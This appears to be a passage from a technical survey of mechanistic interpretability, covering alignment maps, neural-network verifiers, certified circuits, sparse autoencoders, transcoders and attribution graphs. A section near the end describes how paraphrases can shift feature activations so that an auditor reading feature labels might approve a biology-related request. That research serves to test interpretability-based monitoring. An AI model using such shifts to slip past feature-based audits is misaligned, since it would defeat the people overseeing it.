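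A positive result from a linear map isn't conclusive either. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm, and finds such cases in experiments. With a more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't refute the algorithm, because the model might still represent grammatical number properly somewhere else. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map may learn some of the task.

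*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tightens the restriction further by defining representations with linear maps that cannot amplify activations, so a map cannot turn a faint signal into a strong one. It also points out that a given network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map.

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The map in the proof would then score poorly, because its lookup table grows with the number of inputs. However, it is hard to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Researchers faced the same question with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a variable from a model's activations. They proposed several answers, including measuring how much a probe could memorise and counting the bits needed to describe it, but never agreed on one. A related idea is to penalise longer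 proofs about the model.

A tester can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on both the trained model and a randomly initialised copy, instead of deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. A map that does equally well on both models provides no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This comparison would have shown that the eight-layer maps for Pythia provide no such evidence, but it can't determine which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

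### New inputs and several valid descriptions

Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best studied through generalisation and prediction. A map that only memorises should fail on inputs it has not seen. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names, the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it remained perfect, and a linear map still did reasonably well.

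This is strong evidence that the perfect scores on random models depended on familiar names. It also shows how much the result depends on what a tester counts as new, since a tester who used unseen sentences but didn't think to separate the names would have missed the problem.

Testing on new inputs also fails to distinguish the two algorithms in the experiment with matching pairs. Sutter and colleagues scored those maps on new random inputs, and non-linear maps still gave the wrong algorithm a nearly perfect score. Success on new inputs can show that a map has captured a regular relationship between activations and variables, but the map may have learned to compute part of that relationship itself.

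Some researchers would accept that a network has several valid descriptions. Physicists, likewise, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. They note that defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar argument when critics objected that swapping activations can switch on pathways that are normally inactive.

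If uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to identify one explanation, since choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one in their experiments. They recommend requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states, with a causal justification for anything left out, and testing it against several criteria.

It is reasonable to accept several descriptions when they agree about everything the user intends to do. The four-bit system shows how they can disagree. Someone who believes that it stores P and Q separately and compares them at the end would expect damage to the component holding P to change the answer. But the system's output depends only on R, so flipping P changes nothing. Under the map, the same damage counts as flipping both P and Q, which also leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged. Both descriptions are consistent with the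 result, but an engineer who relied on the algorithm without the map would repair or disable the wrong part.

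## Proving that a circuit matches its network

A circuit and the whole network produce the same kind of output, so a tester can compare them without an alignment map. The claim that their outputs agree is weaker than a claim about which algorithm the network follows, but a neural-network verifier can sometimes prove agreement for infinitely many inputs.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition describing an unacceptable output, then looks for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. If no such input exists, the property holds. The user therefore has to supply the negation of the property they want to prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a standard file format that works this way.

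Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The ReLU function returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output y is the sum of the two neurons' values. To prove that y never exceeds 1, the verifier looks for an x that makes y greater than 1.

The method that needs the least computation tracks each neuron's range separately. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is sound but too loose to settle the question, because the method doesn't take into account that the two neurons can't both be on.

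An exact method splits the problem into cases. ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning it is made of straight segments. If x is positive, the second neuron is off and y = x. If x is negative, the first is off and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. A network with n neurons that could be on or off has up to 2ⁿ cases, although many may be impossible. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each.

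The third method replaces each curve with a straight line that never falls below it. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1, so the verifier proves the property without splitting. The best current tools combine such linear bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split any region where the bounds are too loose, and repeat on each part.

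Softmax and sigmoid functions are curved, so no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly. Attention also multiplies activations together. A verifier can still bound these operations above and below with simpler functions, and tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into smaller cases, but the bounds may never become tight enough for a proof.

A verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time, or if it finds no counterexample and its bounds are too loose to prove the property. This result is not evidence for or against the property. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, so a stronger tool could settle many of the problems that SuperSimple could not.

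### The circuit beside the network

Testing a circuit on a few inputs can miss components that affect the output on nearby inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0.5 the second neuron is off, so removing it doesn't change the output. But at x = 0.6 the network returns 0.7 and the reduced circuit returns 0.6.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to rule out such failures. Verifiers usually check one network at a time, so they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. Both halves receive the same input z, and the components outside the circuit stay at a constant, such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that

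|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in a continuous region. For an image classifier, f_G(z) is the network's score for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's score for it, and δ is the tolerance. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel.

This guarantee still depends on the constant that replaces the removed components. Hadad and colleagues therefore define another guarantee, in which the circuit runs on a fixed image x while the full network runs on a second image z. The joined network copies the activations of all the removed components from the run on z into the circuit. The verifier must prove that, for every z in the region, the circuit's score stays within δ of the network's normal score on x. The proof covers every combination of values the removed components can take in that region, whereas tests that swap activations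 between inputs can only sample those combinations. With a third copy of the network, the verifier can check both guarantees at once.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove each one whose removal passes the test. The sampling version tests only the chosen images, usually three from the same class, while the certified version requires a proof for the whole region. They then ran the verifier on the finished circuits from both versions, with these average results:

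| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
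| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

A filter is a component that looks for one pattern across an image, and "robust" means that the verifier proved agreement over the region. The certified circuits score 100% by construction, since the search accepts a removal only with a proof. It is more interesting that most sampled circuits failed and that the certified ones were only slightly larger. But three images are a weak test, and a sampling method that also tried altered images might have done better. The percentages also exclude the 1–5% of cases where the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

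The certificate covers only the correct class's score. With the tolerance of 2 that Hadad and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, another class could still overtake the correct one in the circuit. They also tried other criteria on MNIST. 73.0% of sampled circuits were robust when the circuit had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, but only 6.0% were when no class's score could change by more than 4.

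A larger region makes the guarantee stronger but the circuit less useful as an explanation. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit.

Checking all reachable replacement values gave similar results. Between 33.3% and 63.3% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust, depending on the dataset and the replacement. For CIFAR-10, these rates exclude the 31% of cases that timed out. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and on MNIST they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. The reachable values may be closer to normal activations than zeros are. On CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was only 0.1, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters and so explained very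 little.

All four networks are small vision models without attention. A continuous region makes sense for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no text halfway between two tokens. For a language model, the region would have to consist of embeddings or internal activations. Somani's proof about quotation marks, for example, covered small changes to the circuit's final activations. Such a region may contain many points that no text produces, so a counterexample there might never occur in use.

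### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues use a network of six components to show that a "minimal" circuit can mean four different things. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and ⊕ stands for XOR. The components are:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The network returns the XOR of all six values. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for every input.

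| Kind | Requirement | Example | What could still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six | v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | Nothing, though v₁ alone would be a smaller circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | Nothing |

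Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five gives a wrong answer. Without v₂, for instance, the circuit returns x₁ ⊕ x₂. The full network is a better example because removing v₆ doesn't change the answer.

The circuit containing only v₁ and the one containing v₂ and v₄ share no components, yet each reproduces the network exactly and has no unnecessary components. Proving that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

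### When a greedy search stops too early

Stronger kinds of minimality usually require more tests. For a network with 72 components, a binary search that removes whole blocks from a fixed list can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven tests. One pass through the components takes 72 tests. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but could take 2,628 tests.

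On the six-component network, a greedy search removes v₆ and then stops, regardless of the order or number of passes. It keeps five components when one would be enough. To get further, it would have to remove v₂ and v₃ together, but it only tries one component at a time.

The search gets stuck because the faithfulness test isn't monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here, v₁ alone is a faithful circuit, adding v₂ makes it unfaithful, and then adding v₃ makes it faithful again.

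With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, it would have some component c that the smaller one lacks. When the search tried to remove c, the whole smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity the circuit without c would have been faithful. The search would then have removed c, so c could not be in the final circuit.

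Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the whole input region, and the network's reachable activations must be "closed under concatenation". This means that if one input produces certain activations in some components, and another input produces certain activations in others, a single input must produce both sets together. Under these conditions, a component added to the circuit takes a value that the test already covered.

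Taken literally, the closure condition fails in any ordinary layered network whose second layer varies over the region. The first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so a first-layer state from one image can't occur with a different second-layer state from another image. The test might still be monotonic in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this for the networks in the experiments. The proofs that the circuits agree with their networks don't depend on the theorem.

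Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest faithful circuit using blocking sets, groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest collection that includes a component from each of those gives a lower bound on the circuit's size.

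In the six-part network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so each is a blocking set by itself. Using this method, one would wrongly conclude that a faithful circuit needs all five, although v₁ is enough.

On MNIST, the search for blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than the resulting lower bound, and some matched it. Timeouts also weaken any claim of minimality, because a search that removes components only with a proof must keep any component for which the verifier returns "unknown". The final circuit may then be minimal only relative to what the verifier could prove in the time allowed, which was 45 seconds per query in the main experiments.

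### What hardness results imply

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network. This is because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles, as they do in one set of problems in the 2026 competition.

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can check the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" by computing ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting the outputs of all the clause neurons from 1 gives a first output that is 1 only if every clause is true. Values such as 0.5 could also make this output 1 without solving the puzzle, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For values between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that makes the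 first output 1 and the second 0 is therefore the same as solving the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

Circuit discovery adds another search on top of this one. A network with 72 filters has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible circuits, and checking even one can be a hard verification problem. Hadad and colleagues note that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute, citing among other evidence a 2025 study of circuit discovery by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham. That study also introduced quasi-minimality and the binary search for it, which keeps the number of tests small but doesn't make each test easier.

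*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether any text makes an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, give a particular answer. If texts can be any length, no algorithm can decide this for every encoder with hard attention and sufficiently expressive scoring. Limiting the length makes the question decidable but still hard. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes it decidable for encoders whose position information repeats at regular intervals, though deciding it could take a very long time.

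These results concern whole classes of networks and don't determine how long verifying a particular one will take. A verifier might check a given property of a given model in one second. Undecidability also can't apply to a single model with a fixed maximum input length, but trying every text is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

The difficulty of verification can also depend on how the weights express a function. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It takes neurons that are always on or always off over the region and replaces them with ones that can switch, so the verifier has more cases to consider.

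Training also affects how often a verifier times out. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, each with 10,000 properties and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of the properties for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.33% for a wider version. For two networks with the same architectures, trained to resist larger changes to the image, it timed out on only about 1.3%. Neither network size nor worst-case theory would have predicted these differences, so people have to run the verifier to find out how often it will finish in time.

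### The scale of current verification

Verification tools compete each year on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems in those sets, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Researchers propose the problems and time limits, and the participants vote on which sets to include, so the 94% isn't a success rate for networks in general.

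The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2. It appeared in 18 problems about small changes to photographs, some allowing only one pixel to change. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because the network's operations and the size of the input region also matter.

The competition's transformers differ greatly from current language models. One set uses two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. They are unusually small by design and use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation. Another set has image generators, some of which use vision transformers. The generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

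In one set that does involve text, a language model converts sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, into lists of 30 numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier checks that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in a box around a sentence's known paraphrases. The check doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box.

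A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but users usually have to trust a verifier's verdict that none exists, because it comes without a proof that another program could check. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer or missing counterexample, NeuralSAT had 94, and the new tool Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. One set of problems contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that others can check.

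Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold for the model as it runs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round every result, and different software can round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore reran each counterexample in one fixed version of the software. They did not penalise counterexamples that missed the output condition by at most 0.0001, but they also did not let them overturn another tool's proof. An error of that size hardly matters to a circuit certificate with a tolerance of 2, but it could matter to a claim about which of two nearly tied tokens a model will choose.

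## Checking the replacement networks used to interpret larger models

Researchers have proved that circuits match their networks, but only in small models. The neurons of larger language models are hard to read directly because a single neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore train a sparse, more readable replacement network to imitate part of the model, and interpret its components instead. Many published explanations of large models describe a replacement network, and they apply to the model only if both compute the same thing in the same way.

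### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The two main kinds of replacement network have the same structure. For activations h at one layer, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define them as

SAE(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ h

TC(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(h)

The encoder matrix W₁ helps give each of many features a score, and the function φ sets low scores to zero. The decoder matrix W₂ combines the remaining active features into a list of numbers as long as h, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder (TC) is trained to reproduce what the model's MLP computes from that input. In GPT-2, h contains 768 numbers and each replacement network has 24,576 features. On average, about 74 features are active at once in the layer 6 autoencoder.

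Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies transcoders to models of cell data, gives the quantity to minimise as

‖TC(h) − MLP(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists the features' activations. The first term is the squared error and the second adds up the activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but increases the error. To train an autoencoder, researchers use h as the target instead of MLP(h).

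An autoencoder's features describe what an activation contains but not how the MLP produced it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that each feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so circuits traced through an MLP can become too large to analyse. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so that one feature's direct effect on a later one depends on a fixed weight, the product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector.

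### Labels that also fit random networks

Replacement networks have too many features for people to name by hand, so a language model usually labels each feature after reading texts that activate it. To score the label, researchers mark words in other texts and ask a language model which marks match the label. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the original model may not have learned anything that corresponds to the feature.

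In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

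A random network can still produce features that are easy to label because a token such as "cat" has the same embedding every time. A feature can then be active only for "cat", and the label "the word cat" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active for only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But a high average score for the labels is evidence of learned computation only if a random copy of the model scores clearly lower.

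### Attribution graphs and error terms

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a complete replacement model, but errors at one layer change the inputs to the next.

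To explain the model's output on a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement network's errors. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and keep both fixed. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The corrected replacement produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

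This agreement is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Suppose an MLP computes x² and a transcoder computes 2x. For x = 3, the outputs are 9 and 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected transcoder returns 9. If x changes to 4 while the error term stays at 3, the MLP returns 16 and the corrected transcoder returns 11. A transcoder that computes 6x would need an error term of −9 at x = 3, and with that correction it would return 15 at x = 4. Both corrected transcoders match the MLP at x = 3, but the second predicts the effect of changing x much better.

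An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t with attention held fixed. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the transcoder applies φ. Error terms have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace an explanation back beyond one. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

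*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the intermediate step of identifying the state.

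For 36+59, the graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. One group of features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a feature adds up contributions from the two numbers before applying its threshold. If a feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it would also have to be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because the second pair of sums has the same digits in the same places as the first, and so the same combined score. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

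Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets other researchers make these graphs for open-weight models. Each graph describes a single prompt, so it doesn't establish a rule for a whole domain. The fixed weights between features apply to every prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together, which makes the weights hard to interpret.

### How well the substitute matches the model

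Ameisen and colleagues also measured how often a replacement matches the original model without the error terms. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

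They then ablated features in the original model to test the graphs' predictions. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. However, some agreement was almost inevitable, because the tests kept attention fixed, and when attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the weights. The tests are therefore informative mainly about whether the predicted effects continue through further features to the output.

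In a broader test, researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the replacement's mechanism matches the original's more closely.

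The interventions in individual case studies are also coarse. The researchers usually changed groups of features together and chose the layer where this had the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed too little. A successful intervention is evidence that a mechanism exists, but only weak evidence of how much of the model's answer depends on it.

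Some graphs leave out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, B, to a feature that marks the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method treats as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error terms can be just as serious a problem. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

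### Attacking features with paraphrases

An auditor might use active features to decide whether a request is dangerous, but this works only if a harmless change of wording leaves the relevant features active. Ladner and Althoff tested this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change.

The experiment used replacement networks for five open models and sentences from Wikipedia articles. Each sentence had a target word with several meanings. The paraphrases changed only the words before the target, because later words can't affect its activations. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, and a medium one replaced every content word before the target. For a major paraphrase, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target.

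For each sentence and layer, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every activation across the paraphrases. They then searched the box defined by these ranges for the point that changed the top 20 features most. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 20 that share eight features score 8/32, or 0.25. The table gives the overlap at each network's worst layer.

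| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
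| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.05 means only about two of the 20 features remain. The GPT-2 autoencoder is the extreme case. Neither kind of replacement is consistently more stable than the other.

These figures describe the worst points the search found in each box, and those points may not correspond to any sentence. If two paraphrases produced the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), even if no paraphrase produced it. One example involves a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at "culture" had biological labels, and the search found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who saw only the new labels might approve the request, but Ladner and Althoff did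 not identify a sentence that produces this point.

### Certifying the difference

Stable features aren't enough, because a replacement network that always activated the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also limit the difference between the replacement and the model. For every h in the box, a bound δ must satisfy

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

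The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any single number. To certify δ, a verifier treats the replacement and the part it imitates as one network that outputs their difference. It bounds each feature's score over the box, encloses φ between straight lines, and combines the encoder and decoder into one smaller matrix. It can then subtract the two linear parts before computing the final range.

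Subtracting an autoencoder's output from its input h before computing bounds can give a tighter bound on the difference than bounding the two separately. Suppose h is one number between 1 and 2, and the autoencoder returns 0.9h. Bounding the output separately gives a range of 0.9 to 1.8, which allows a difference of up to 1.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1h, which is at most 0.2.

The verifier repeats the check with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove, while an attack searches the box for the largest real difference. The smallest valid δ lies between these two bounds. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified bound was typically below 1. Both bounds rose in later layers, so loose verification can't be the only reason for the increase.

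Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, adding a penalty for the size of the set of possible differences. This reduced the certified bound by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9. However, the median bound was still about 50, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. For inputs close to the originals, where each activation could change by at most 0.01, retraining instead raised the median bound from 11.0 to 30.4.

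The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 by showing that fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible score. It proved this for only two or three of the original top 20 features, though others may stay there too.

### When the model changes too

A changed list of features doesn't necessarily mean that the replacement is unfaithful. A paraphrase may change what the model itself computes, and the active features of a faithful replacement should then change too. GPT-2 changed its most probable next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of retained features to this fragility.

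That explanation is plausible, but the certified bounds are too loose to confirm it. At layer 6, the median box allowed each activation to move at most about 0.7 from the box's centre, far less than the bound of 50 on the autoencoder's error. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but the certificate can't separate changes in the model from mistakes in its replacement. Even a very accurate replacement could lack a feature for some unsafe concept.

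The certificates don't cover the whole model either. Ladner and Althoff built a separate box at each layer from recorded activations, because following one set of inputs through every layer would make the bounds too loose. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff suggest using larger boxes, giving the verifier more time, or retraining parts of the model so that its outputs vary less.

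## Altering a model so that its circuits can be proved

When a trained model is too complex for a verifier to analyze, researchers can change the model. Some train it from the start to have small circuits, and others replace the operations that are hard for a solver to handle. Any proof they obtain applies to the changed model, so they need other evidence to apply it to the original.

### Training with few connections

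Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

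The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other node fixed at its average over the training text. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

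The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks the opening brackets, averages the marks over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model and found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's size is, because the search for small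 circuits didn't optimise for it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues therefore consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports. Removing weights from a trained model would take less computation, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this didn't simplify the circuits of two vision transformers.

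To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

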